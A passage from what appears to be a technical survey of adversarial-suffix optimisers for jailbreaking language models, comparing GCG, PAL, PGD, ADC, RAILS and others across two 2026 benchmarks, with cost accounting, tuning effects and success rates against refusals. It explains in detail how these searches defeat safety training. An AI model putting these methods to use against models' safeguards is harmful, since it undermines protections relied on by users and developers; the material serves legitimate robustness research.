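The approximation is somewhat unfair to methods like PEZ. It counts 6N operations per token for a gradient step, 4N of them for the backward pass. Half of the backward pass computes gradients for the model's weights, which an attack can skip, so a gradient step could take about 4N operations per token. With exact accounting, these methods would get about 50% more steps. GCG would gain almost nothing, since it uses nearly all its compute for forward passes.

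Counting queries to the model can be even more misleading than counting steps. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) compares its attack on closed models with TAP, in which one language model writes attack prompts and another judges the results. TAP used an average of 92 queries for each request and PAL up to 25,000, yet on one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo a successful attack cost $1.68 with TAP and $0.88 with PAL. TAP costs more per query because its queries are longer and it also has to pay for the other two models.

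Running time depends too much on the software to be a fair way to rank optimisers. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their implementation of GCG with a popular one, nanoGCG, using the same settings on the same 45 tasks. The final losses were nearly equal (0.60 and 0.63), but their version took about 60 minutes per run and nanoGCG took about 149. This was partly because nanoGCG repeatedly emptied the GPU's memory cache.

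Programming errors can also distort results, and changing the budget does not correct for them. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox of twelve attacks, describes the field's code as fragmented and often buggy. The toolbox tracks the computation each attack uses and produces the same result on every run.

### The two benchmarks of 2026

Both benchmarks compare optimisers under a FLOP budget, but on different tasks and with no model in common.

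| | *Claudini* | Ben-Tov and Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisers | 33 | 14 |
| Target text | 10 random tokens | Opening of a compliant reply to a harmful instruction |
| Suffix | 15 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Budget per run | 10¹⁷ FLOPs | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs |
| Models | Two from Meta (Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B), two from Google (Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-7B) and Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-26B |
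| Score | Average loss | Average rank by lowest loss |

To measure the search alone, *Claudini* removes any part of a method that is specific to jailbreaking, such as a penalty on refusals or a second model that judges the answers. The input contains no request, only the suffix and the chat template. Random tokens have no pattern to exploit, so a method can do well only by reducing the loss.

The suffix is long enough to hold the whole target, which gives the tasks a known solution on at least one model. One of the AI agents in the study started its search from a suffix that already contained the target and reached an average loss of 0.04 on Qwen-2.5-7B. On the same model, GCG ended at 7.62, and the best published method, after tuning, averaged 2.24. The scores appear to be averages per target token, as in the paper's pseudocode. If so, the agent's suffixes gave each target token a typical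 probability of 96%, compared with 0.05% for GCG and about 11% for the best published method. The team excluded the trick from its comparison because it bypasses the search, but the result shows that published optimisers still missed existing solutions three years after Carlini and colleagues' test.

Ben-Tov and Sharif chose a more realistic task, for which nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so they could compare optimisers only with one another. They ran each optimiser on 15 harmful instructions with three random seeds, giving 45 runs per model and 180 in all. For each combination of model, instruction and seed, they ranked the 14 optimisers by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged the ranks. Ranking stops a few very hard instructions from dominating the result, but it ignores the size of each lead.

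Their statistical test treats two optimisers as different if their average ranks are at least 1.48 apart. PAL ranked best, averaging about 3 against about 4.5 for GCG, a gap just large enough to pass the test. MAC, a version of GCG that smooths the gradient over successive steps, averaged about 3.5, too close to GCG to pass. PAL's lead is less certain than the test result implies, because the test assumes that all 180 cases are independent, yet the three runs on each model and instruction differ only in their random seed. Counting each set of three as one case would leave 60 cases and raise the threshold to about 2.6, well above PAL's lead.

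The two benchmarks rank the families of optimiser similarly. Descendants of GCG lead both, and the older gradient methods do worse. HotFlip, which never checks its estimates against the real loss, came last among the 14 optimisers Ben-Tov and Sharif tested. The early continuous relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, are near the bottom of both rankings, although two newer relaxations that only *Claudini* tested did about as well as GCG.

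Beam search, which builds the suffix one token at a time, also did poorly in both studies. Unused budget could explain the result in Ben-Tov and Sharif's runs, because the search stops once the suffix is complete and some runs used less than a tenth of the budget. *Claudini* restarted it until the budget ran out, and it still ranked 29th of 33.

The results for methods without gradients are harder to reconcile. *Claudini* classed four of its 33 methods as gradient-free, and all four ranked 22nd or lower. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that RAL, a version of PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, was about as good as GCG. These results don't directly contradict each other, since *Claudini* did not include RAL.

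The order also depends on how much computation the optimisers get. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked them by the best loss reached partway through the budget and compared that order with the final one. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.98 at a third of the budget but only 0.58 at a thirtieth. Beam search did relatively well early on because it reaches a low loss quickly, but it then stops improving. Someone who can run only a short attack on each request may therefore need a different optimiser from someone who can run GCG for its full 500 steps.

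### Why the benchmarks disagree about one attack

The clearest conflict concerns the modified GCG of Sitawarin and colleagues, which they published in two versions. PAL attacks closed models by taking gradients from an open "proxy" model and using the closed model only to score candidates. GCG++ applies many of the same improvements when the attacker has the model's weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked PAL first, but they used the target model as its own proxy, which makes PAL much like GCG++. In *Claudini*, GCG++ came 17th with an average loss of 6.83, while plain GCG came 8th with 4.43. GCG++ did worse than GCG on all five models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

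Budget size does not explain the conflict, since PAL also led Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the budget the *Claudini* team used. The type of task is a more plausible explanation, but there is some evidence against it. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated their comparison on embedding models, which search engines use to match documents to queries. In this task, the optimiser adds text to a document so that it matches certain queries. The task involves no target text and no refusals, yet PAL came first again, and the overall ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the jailbreak ranking.

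The target text explains part of GCG++'s original success. Sitawarin and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 is very likely to start its replies with a space, which the standard targets did not allow for. Adding the space raised GCG's success at producing the exact target from 56% to 76%, and all their other changes together raised it only to 80%. In both 2026 benchmarks every optimiser gets the same targets, so neither version can benefit from a better target. That may be why GCG++ had no advantage in *Claudini*, but it doesn't explain why GCG++ did worse than plain GCG there, or why PAL won elsewhere.

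PAL's success may have more to do with its settings. By default it tests 128 candidates per step, while GCG and GCG++ test 512, so PAL gets almost four times as many steps under a FLOP budget. MAC, which came second, tests 256. The top three in Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking are therefore in order of batch size, with the smallest first. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute PAL's lead to slight changes in how it samples candidates, and they see it as a sign of how sensitive optimisers are to their settings. They did not run plain GCG with 128 candidates, so their results don't show how much of the lead comes from batch size alone.

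If *Claudini* kept GCG++'s default batch size of 512, GCG++ would have had no such advantage over GCG. But the batch size is probably not the whole explanation. *Claudini* later tuned the settings of the 25 best methods, which should have included GCG++, yet GCG++ was not among the 12 whose tuned results it published.

Another possible cause is the loss. GCG++ was designed to work with either the token-forcing loss or an alternative called the CW loss, which for each target token is

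max(0, highest score among the other tokens − score of the target token)

The scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose the target is "Purple", and the model gives it a probability of 40% and the next most likely token 30%. The CW loss is then zero, because greedy decoding would already produce "Purple", but the token-forcing loss is still 0.92. The CW loss doesn't reward raising the probability any further, so an optimiser that uses it would look worse than it is in a benchmark that scores the token-forcing loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the token-forcing loss for every optimiser, including PAL. The *Claudini* paper describes the same approach in general, but it does not specify the loss or the batch size for GCG++.

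The benchmarks may therefore have tested two algorithms that work differently. Running both versions on both sets of tasks, with the same loss and batch size, would show whether they do. Until someone does this, neither PAL's first place nor GCG++'s 17th is a reliable measure of the underlying method.

### Tuning the baseline

Settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *Claudini* tuned each of 25 methods with 100 trials of Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. For GCG, this lowered the average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, which raised the typical probability per target token from 1.2% to 3.8%. The best newer method scored 3.23 with its published settings, so tuning GCG, a 2023 algorithm, helped almost as much as replacing it.

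Tuning GCG with Optuna on Qwen-2.5-7B alone improved it on all five models. Several descendants also improved, and four of them still beat GCG when all had been tuned. The best, I-GCG, reached 2.51. The newer methods therefore seem to contain real improvements, but comparing a carefully tuned new method with GCG's defaults will exaggerate them.

Tuning can also make an optimiser worse. ADC, a continuous relaxation, improved from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen-2.5-7B but got worse on each of the other four models, and its average rose from 4.47 to 6.03. TAO, a descendant of GCG, also got slightly worse on average. The team found that Optuna kept lowering the loss on the tuning targets while the loss on new targets stopped improving. Good settings for one model may therefore be poor for another, and a fair comparison has to test them on targets and models not used in the tuning.

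Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly used each method's published settings, and acknowledge that they did not tune them for each model. Their ranking is a good guide for choosing an existing attack to run as it is, but weaker evidence about which algorithm is best, especially when the gap is as small as the one between PAL and GCG.

### From a lower loss to a successful attack

Random targets let researchers compare searches without interference from safety training, but a jailbreak is a different task. A compliant reply opens with ordinary text, so once the model has produced the first few words, the rest may follow easily. Some attacks therefore concentrate on the first token. This strategy does not help with random targets, where each token is about as hard to produce as the one before. *Claudini* warns that a method with a poor score on its benchmark is not necessarily weak, since the method may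 depend on features that were removed or that only help with real requests.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark is closer to real use, but its score is still a loss. To check whether the loss tracks jailbreak success, they had the models answer the requests with the finished suffixes attached, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a model trained to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded. The rankings by loss and by judged success had a correlation of 0.90.

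This is good evidence that better optimisation leads to more successful jailbreaks. However, the figure covers all 14 optimisers, from HotFlip to PAL, and such large differences in quality are easy to detect by any measure. It could be just as high if the top three were in a different order. It also compares averages, so it doesn't show that the suffix with the lowest loss for a particular request is most likely to work.

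The loss is a much worse guide for comparing models. Sitawarin and colleagues used PAL on Llama 2 and an early version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and recorded how often each model produced the exact target and how often it gave an answer that people judged harmful.

| Model | Exact target | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28% | 78% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo is the more robust of the two models when judged by the exact target, but it gave harmful answers far more often. It often complied in its own words, for example by starting directly with the requested text. On a later version of the same model, only 6 of 37 successful attacks produced the target word for word. A high loss can therefore mean that the search was weak, that the model is robust, or that the model would have complied but begun its answer differently.

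## Continuous relaxations and the loss of quality on return to tokens

GCG spends more than 99% of its computation on checking candidates. An optimiser that followed the gradient directly, as attacks on images do, could skip most of those checks, but it needs inputs that it can change by small amounts, and tokens can't be changed that way. A continuous relaxation therefore replaces the tokens with real numbers, optimises those, and converts the result back to tokens.

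The best-known early relaxations, GBDA (2021) and PEZ (2023), did well on the tasks their designers tried but failed on chat models. Two relaxations from 2024 do about as well as GCG on average with the same amount of computation. Comparing the old methods with the new ones gives some evidence of why the old ones failed.

### GBDA: a table of probabilities

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, a method designed to fool text classifiers. It optimises a table Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into token probabilities, and the goal is for texts sampled from these probabilities to usually fool the classifier.

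Drawing a token at random blocks the gradient, because a tiny change in the probabilities either leaves the drawn token as it was or switches it to a completely different one. GBDA avoids this by drawing a mixture of tokens at each position, using a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

p̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / ∑ᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

Here p̃ᵢⱼ is the weight of token j at position i, gᵢⱼ is random noise, and the temperature T controls how evenly the weight is spread. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1.0 and 0.5, their weights are 62% and 38% at T = 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the mixture approaches a single token, chosen with the probabilities in the table.

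The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, ∑ⱼ p̃ᵢⱼE(j), so the loss changes smoothly with Θ. Each step is ordinary gradient descent, averaged over several random mixtures:

Θ ← Θ − η × (average of ∇L over the samples)

where η is the step size. Guo and colleagues used 10 samples per step and 100 steps, or 1,000 gradients. If each gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, this is about 1% of a standard GCG run. (The original attack also ran two other models, to keep the text fluent and close in meaning to the original.)

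At the end, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the table and stops when one fools the classifier. On news stories, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used text model, from 95.1% to 2.5%. A jailbreak suffix usually has to be found from scratch, whereas GBDA's search started from a real story, and Guo and colleagues note that most attacks needed only a few changed tokens.

### PEZ: vectors with a memory

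PEZ keeps a real-valued vector for each position and rounds it to the nearest token embedding before every run of the model. If P stands for all the vectors together, each step is

P′ = the token embeddings nearest to P

P ← P − γ∇L(P′)

where γ is the step size. The gradient comes from real tokens, but the update applies to the unrounded vectors. Each step takes one gradient, so the 3,000 steps that Wen and colleagues used to find a prompt for an image amount to about 9,000 forward passes, or 3.5% of the number in a GCG run.

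PEZ keeps the unrounded vectors so that the search doesn't get stuck. A simpler method rounds after every step and discards the unrounded vector. If the step was too short to make a different token the nearest, rounding undoes it and the next step repeats it. In PEZ, short steps add up until a different token is nearest. Wen and colleagues took this idea from work on training neural networks with binary weights, where optimisers that keep a continuous copy of the weights had given better accuracy.

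They also measured how much accuracy was lost on return to tokens in an easy task, optimising prompts that made GPT-2 Large classify film reviews. With no optimised prompt, the model was right 80.8% of the time. PEZ raised this to 88.1%, and a "soft" prompt of arbitrary vectors raised it to 93.4%. PEZ therefore achieved a little over half of the soft prompt's improvement.

### The discretisation gap

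The loss of quality can be much larger when a relaxed solution becomes real tokens in a single step. Take the toy vocabulary from the GCG example, where the embeddings are single numbers: sea is 0, lamp is 1, plum is 2 and moss is 5. The target is again "Purple", but the loss now depends on the sum of the embeddings at the two suffix positions:

L = 0.1 + 0.5(u₁ + u₂ − 7)²

| Suffix | u₁ + u₂ | Loss | Probability of "Purple" |
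|---|---|---|---|
| plum plum | 4 | 4.6 | 1% |
| moss moss | 10 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Half plum, half moss at both positions | 7 | 0.1 | 90% |
| plum moss | 7 | 0.1 | 90% |

A relaxed optimiser can stop at the half-and-half mixture, since no other point has a lower loss. If plum has slightly more weight than moss at both positions, rounding gives "plum plum" and the loss rises from 0.1 to 4.6, a discretisation gap of 4.5. "Plum moss" would have worked, but nothing in the mixture shows that the two positions need different tokens.

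GBDA would do better here than plain rounding. It samples each position independently, so half of its samples would be "plum moss" or "moss plum". But if a suffix had ten such pairs, all ten would be correct in only one sample in 1,024.

PEZ fails on this example in a different way. If it starts from "plum plum" with a step size of 0.2, the gradient at each position is u₁ + u₂ − 7, or −3, so both vectors move from 2 to 2.6, then 3.2, then 3.8. This takes them past 3.5, the midpoint between plum and moss, so both tokens switch to moss. The gradient becomes +3, both vectors go back to 3.2, and the suffix is "plum plum" again. PEZ then alternates between these two bad suffixes indefinitely. GCG, which changes one token at a time and checks the result, finds "moss plum" or "plum moss" in its first step if it tests either.

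The identical starting points make this an extreme case, but the problem is general. The gradient at each position approximates the effect of changing that position while the others stay fixed, and PEZ changes them all at once.

### How badly they failed

In both 2026 benchmarks, GBDA and PEZ performed much worse than GCG at equal compute. Ben-Tov and Sharif found them worse than most of the 12 other optimisers they tested, and *Claudini* ranked them 24th and 25th of 33.

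The *Claudini* losses can be compared with the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. That model's loss per target token would be the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.4 for the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2. This comparison is valid only if the published losses are averages per token, as the pseudocode suggests. If they were sums over the ten target tokens, even the method in last place would have given each random target token a typical probability of 17%, which is implausible.

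| Model | Even guessing | GBDA | PEZ | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.9 | 11.17 | 11.98 | 7.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4 | 12.15 | 10.86 | 4.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 12.5 | 13.36 | 17.12 | 5.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.5 | 7.08 | 3.66 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.8 | 11.31 | 12.45 | 3.55 |
| Average | 11.8 | 11.01 | 11.21 | 4.43 |

On four of the five models, the two early relaxations had losses about equal to or higher than uniform guessing over the vocabulary. This is still some improvement, because a language model normally gives a random token much less probability than uniform guessing would. The lowest-ranked methods in the study have average losses of 16 to 18, and an unoptimised suffix probably does at least that badly. But an average loss of 11 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 60,000 for each target token, compared with about one in 80 for GCG.

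Gemma-2-2B is an exception. PEZ's loss there was 3.66, compared with 17.12 on Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, and nobody has explained the difference.

### Why they failed

Both benchmarks gave every optimiser the same FLOP budget, so lack of computation was not the reason. Bad settings probably weren't the reason either. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) tried 256 combinations of settings for GBDA on Vicuna, half of them with a schedule for lowering the temperature. Even with the best combination, GBDA rarely gave the target text a meaningful probability.

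The discretisation gap is a good explanation for GBDA's results. A low temperature makes each sample close to a single token, but as Geisler and colleagues point out, it does not make the probability table settle on one, so the next sample may be a different token. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of 20 positions, a draw contains all 20 of the most likely tokens 12% of the time. At 50%, this happens about once in a million draws. Guo and colleagues warned that drawn texts could fail even when the relaxed loss was low, which is why they drew so many.

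Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* that the loss rises sharply when they optimise token mixtures freely and then round each one to its heaviest token. Most of their solutions spread the weight over many tokens, so the heaviest one was a poor substitute for the mixture.

The same explanation does not work for PEZ, which always computes its loss on real tokens and so has no relaxed solution that could get worse when converted to tokens. PEZ also gets plenty of exact losses, one at each step. With the same FLOP budget, it evaluates about a third as many suffixes as GCG, although many may be repeats. PEZ still did poorly when Ben-Tov and Sharif scored each optimiser by the best loss it reached at any point in the run.

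A more likely reason for PEZ's weakness is that it never uses these losses to choose tokens. When a vector gets close enough to a new token, PEZ switches to that token even if the loss rises. HotFlip, which came last in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, has the same weakness. Adding a step to PEZ that chooses between candidates by their loss, and changing nothing else, would test this explanation, but none of these studies did so.

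Another possibility is that controlling generated text is harder than the tasks for which GBDA and PEZ were designed. A news classifier chooses between a few categories, so a small change to its input may be enough to change its choice. When PEZ searches for a prompt to match an image, each relevant word can improve the score a little. Making a model output ten random tokens offers no such easy progress. Carlini and colleagues found that ARCA lost most of its control when its tokens were further from the output, which supports this explanation.

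However, the harder task probably exposed weaknesses that the methods already had. The type of model was not the obstacle, since GBDA's original targets included a version of GPT-2 trained as a classifier, and Wen and colleagues' film-review prompts were for GPT-2 Large. Text generation is also a less likely cause because Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar ranking on embedding models, which produce no text.

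### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues revived the approach with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers. PGD takes a gradient step, then moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies a constraint. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes PEZ as a version of PGD too, with the real tokens as the constraint. Geisler and colleagues use a looser constraint, which lets each position hold a mixture of tokens whose weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The set of all such mixtures is called the probability simplex.

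After each gradient step, PGD makes two corrections at each position. One is the simplex projection, which subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights sum to one. For example, if a step leaves four tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.5, 0.05 and −0.05, subtracting 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the first two and zero for the others. The softmax in GBDA never produces an exact zero, so every token keeps some weight.

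The entropy projection then limits how evenly the remaining weight is spread. It uses the Gini index:

G = 1 − ∑ⱼ pⱼ²

The index G is zero for a single token and close to one for an even mixture of many. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a G of 0.48. If the current limit is 0.3, PGD moves them away from the even split, to 0.82 and 0.18. With more tokens, this can make some weights negative, and PGD then repeats the simplex projection. G may then not meet the limit exactly after one step, but it does after several.

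At every step, PGD also converts its relaxed suffix to real text by taking the highest-weighted token at each position. It computes the exact loss of that text and saves it if it is the best so far. If the search goes too long without an improvement, it restarts from the saved suffix. Each step therefore takes one gradient and one extra forward pass, equivalent to about four forward passes, while a standard GCG step takes the equivalent of 515.

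Converting a solution's tokens to text and back can also spoil it. Programs normally exchange text rather than token numbers, and the tokeniser may split that text differently. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the tokens "jui" and "cy" become the text "juicy", which is then split into "juic" and "y". This affected only about 2% of their tokens and seldom stopped an attack. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same PGD, deals with the problem by converting each suffix to text and back during the search.

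With one minute of GPU time per request, PGD got past Vicuna's refusals 87% of the time, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%. Geisler and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. This is a lenient test, and it may explain why GBDA scored as high as 40%. With 100 requests, the difference between PGD and GCG could easily be due to chance.

PGD reportedly matches GCG in up to ten times less time, but the one-minute test does not show that it needs less computation. In a minute, PGD completed about 1,700 steps, while GCG completed about 18, each testing 256 candidates. This is equivalent to about 6,800 forward passes for PGD and 4,700 for GCG. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, so at least part of its speed probably came from better use of the GPU.

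The entropy projection made little measurable difference to the loss. The full method had a loss of 0.078 on Vicuna. Without the entropy projection the loss was 0.085, and removing a second feature, which lets the suffix change length, raised it to 0.092. These differences are within the statistical error. Geisler and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement over GBDA came from the choice of relaxation. The simplex projection alone already removes most tokens. In one example on the Falcon model, the two projections together reduced about 65,000 possible tokens per position to about 10.

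It is unclear whether the relaxation or the exact checks explain the difference in results between PGD and GBDA, because the ablation did not test PGD without those checks. PGD checks a real suffix at every step and can return to the best one, while GBDA, as originally designed, draws real texts only at the end. Geisler and colleagues also found that PGD sometimes ran for many iterations without finding a better suffix, so it had narrowed the gap but not closed it.

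### Tightening the constraint as the loss falls

ADC, the method of Hu and colleagues, starts with almost no limit on the mixtures and tightens the limit as the search succeeds. After each gradient step, it keeps only the S heaviest tokens at each position and sets the rest to zero, where

S = e^(number of target tokens the model gets wrong)

For a ten-token target, S is about 22,000 when all ten tokens are wrong, which is hardly a restriction. It falls to 148 with five wrong, 20 with three wrong and one with none wrong, at which point each position holds a single real token. S is usually not a whole number, so ADC lets some positions keep one more token than others. With two wrong, S is 7.4, so in a 20-token suffix eight random positions keep eight tokens each and the other twelve keep seven.

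The toy example shows why gradual tightening helps. At the half-and-half mixture, u₁ and u₂ are both 3.5. If a tighter limit pushes the first position to 80% plum, u₁ falls to 2.6 and the loss rises to 0.5. The gradient then increases the share of moss at the second position until u₂ reaches 4.4 and the loss returns to 0.1. Further tightening leads to "plum moss". If both positions are rounded at once, the second can't adjust to the change in the first. No schedule can help if none of the real suffixes near the mixture works.

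Hu and colleagues also avoid the softmax, which can freeze a search. If a softmax turns scores w into weights z, the gradient for the score of token k is

∂L/∂wₖ = zₖ(gₖ − ∑ⱼ zⱼgⱼ)

where gₖ is the gradient with respect to the weight itself. When zₖ is close to zero, so is the whole expression, and the token can hardly recover even if it would now help. ADC changes the weights directly, so a token that it has set to zero can return at the next step. The argument is most convincing for plain gradient descent. GBDA uses an optimiser called Adam, which enlarges the steps for entries with small gradients, so the softmax may have harmed it less.

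The other precautions against getting stuck are large steps, heavy momentum (each step mostly continues the direction of earlier ones) and 16 searches from different random starting points. ADC also tests the heaviest tokens after every step and stops as soon as one of the 16 suffixes works. Hu and colleagues count each step as three forward passes, because computing gradients for the input alone takes about as much work as one forward pass. A full run of 5,000 steps with 16 starts therefore takes 240,000 passes, 93% of a GCG run, because ADC needs less compute per step but takes many more steps.

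Hu and colleagues report that, on the HarmBench requests, ADC had the highest success rate of any attack they compared on seven of eight models. On R2D2, an adversarially trained version of the Zephyr chat model, ADC succeeded 26.5% of the time, while earlier token-level attacks, including GCG, had almost never worked. A model that resists GCG may therefore still be vulnerable to an optimiser that searches differently.

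### Other relaxations

Exponentiated gradient descent stays on the simplex without any projection. It multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient, then divides by the total:

pⱼ ← pⱼ exp(−ηgⱼ) / ∑ᵥ pᵥ exp(−ηgᵥ)

This also avoids much of the trouble with the softmax. The factor that multiplies each weight does not depend on the weight's size, so a useful token's weight can grow from one in a million to a substantial share in about 14 steps if it is multiplied by e at each step. But a weight of exactly zero stays at zero. Biswas and colleagues turned the method into an attack in 2025. *Claudini* lists it among its baselines but has no result for it in the main comparison, so how it compares with GCG at equal compute remains unclear.

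Langevin methods add random noise to each gradient step, so that the search can leave a poor solution. One such method, FluentPrompt, uses the update

P ← nearest tokens to (P − η∇L + √(2ηβ) z)

where z is random noise and β controls its strength. In Wen and colleagues' film-review test, it scored 88.3%, about the same as PEZ. COLD-Attack applies the same idea to the scores behind the token probabilities, and finished last in *Claudini* with an average loss of 17.77. That ranking is hardly a fair test of its original purpose. COLD-Attack was designed to write fluent text that avoids refusals, and the *Claudini* team removed both of those goals to compare the searches alone.

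Regularised relaxation, which adds a penalty to the continuous optimisation, came second to last with 16.48. The removal of jailbreak-specific parts can't explain this poor result, because the method had none. Its settings may still have been wrong for the task, because the team tuned only the 25 best methods.

### Equal averages, very different results

PGD and ADC almost exactly matched GCG's average loss in *Claudini*. PGD did so without its original token weighting, which counted the first target token five times as much as each of the others because the first word matters most in a jailbreak. The last column below shows ADC after the team tuned its settings on Qwen-2.5-7B.

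| Model | GCG | PGD | ADC | ADC, tuned on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 | 5.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 | 7.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 5.74 |
| Average | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.47 | 6.03 |

PGD behaves much like GCG on every model, but ADC's results vary widely between models. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC reached a loss of 0.27, which corresponds to a typical probability of 76% per target token. No other published method got its loss on that model below 1.2 with its default settings. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ADC's typical probability per target token was about 0.02%, worse than GCG's.

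The sparsity rule may be part of the reason. ADC tightens its limit on the number of tokens per position only when the model starts to predict the target tokens correctly. If most predictions stay wrong, each position keeps hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the heaviest one poorly approximates the mixture. A search would then end with a very low loss if it solved the relaxed problem, and with an almost arbitrary suffix otherwise. *Claudini* does not report ADC's relaxed losses, which would show whether this happened on Qwen.

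ADC is also sensitive to its settings. The version tuned on Qwen improved only on Qwen, and on Llama 2 it did worse than random guessing. Someone testing a single model can tune ADC for that model and may get much better results than with GCG. This sensitivity is a serious drawback when comparing models, because a high loss may only mean that the settings do not suit the model. The AI agents in *Claudini* nevertheless built their best optimisers for random targets on ADC, mainly by changing how it computes gradients and retuning it.

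## Search without gradients, and models trained to attack

PGD and ADC follow the gradient at every step, and GCG uses it to shortlist tokens. Other optimisers don't use the gradient. They change the suffix at random and keep the changes that lower the loss, so they can attack a model using its token probabilities, without access to its weights. Comparing them with GCG also shows how much of GCG's success comes from its gradient, which the studies of the gradient estimate did not settle.

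### Random swaps, buffers and beams

RAL, the simplest of these methods, is PAL with the proxy model removed by Sitawarin and colleagues. At each step, RAL makes 32 candidates by putting random tokens at random positions in the current suffix, then moves to the one with the lowest loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version keeps PAL's loop but uses random numbers instead of the gradient to list tokens for each position. RAL costs about 40% as much to run as PAL because it has no proxy model.

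Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's random search changes a block of neighbouring tokens. As Ben-Tov and Sharif ran it, the block starts at four tokens and shrinks during the search, because a large random change is useful early but usually damages a suffix that already works fairly well. Each step tests 128 candidates. After 50 steps without an improvement, or 6,400 evaluations, the search discards the suffix and restarts.

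The high success rates that other papers report for random search come mostly from the long handwritten template that the original attack placed around the suffix. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested that template on Gemma-3-12B with a row of exclamation marks in place of an optimised suffix. The average jailbreak score was 72%, compared with 2% for the exclamation marks alone. Optimising the suffix for a single request added at most about six points.

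QCG, by Hayase and colleagues, keeps a buffer of the 128 best suffixes it has found. Each step makes 1,024 candidates with one random token changed, computes their losses and updates the buffer. The buffer prevents QCG from losing a good suffix, whereas RAL can move to a worse one when all 32 of its candidates are bad, and then continues from there.

BEAST builds a suffix from left to right, keeping a beam of 15 partial suffixes. In each round, it samples 15 possible next tokens for each partial suffix from the model's next-token distribution, then keeps the 15 candidates with the lowest loss out of the resulting 225. The suffix is complete after 20 rounds. The search scores at most 4,500 candidates, less than 2% of the number in a standard GCG run.

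BEAST is fast because it never revises a token, but this is also its main weakness. In the earlier toy vocabulary (sea is 0, lamp is 1, plum is 2, moss is 5), suppose the loss is 0.1 + 0.5(u₁ + u₂ − 4)², with a missing token counting as zero. The best suffix is "plum plum", with a loss of 0.1. After one token, though, moss has a loss of 0.6 and plum has 2.1. A beam of one keeps only moss and can then do no better than "moss sea", with a loss of 0.6. A beam of two also keeps plum and finds "plum plum". In a real vocabulary, a good suffix may begin with a token that looks worse than thousands of others, and a beam of 15 will usually drop it.

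### RAILS and the choice of the final suffix

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, which combines random token swaps with a new loss and a new way of choosing which suffix to use. RAILS runs for 400 to 600 steps on a single model and tests 1,024 candidates at each step.

The loss gives most weight to getting the target right from the beginning. For the k-th target token it is

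−log p(tₖ | …) if greedy decoding produces every earlier target token, and 100 otherwise

RAILS multiplies this by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the token-forcing loss. Suppose the target is "Purple turnips sing" and the search has found two suffixes. With suffix A, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and all but "turnips" are the model's top choice. With suffix B, they have probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.99, and all but "Purple" are the top choice. The token-forcing loss is lower for B (1.3) than for A (2.4). But the reply to B would open with a different word, so the high probabilities of the later tokens don't matter. The new loss is 102 for A and 201 for B, so RAILS keeps A.

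When the search ends, RAILS selects 100 suffixes from all those it has tested. Half are the suffixes with the lowest loss, and half are the best from randomly chosen steps. The model then answers the request with each suffix attached, a classifier judges the answers, and up to 20 of the successful suffixes go into the final attack. Nurlanov and colleagues added the randomly chosen steps because the suffixes with the lowest loss are often near copies of one another, so when one fails the others tend to fail too.

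They measured the contribution of each part on Llama 2, with 20-token suffixes and about 250,000 evaluations per attack.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45% |
| RAILS with random swaps only | 42% |
| RAILS without the new loss | 77% |
| Full RAILS | 80% |

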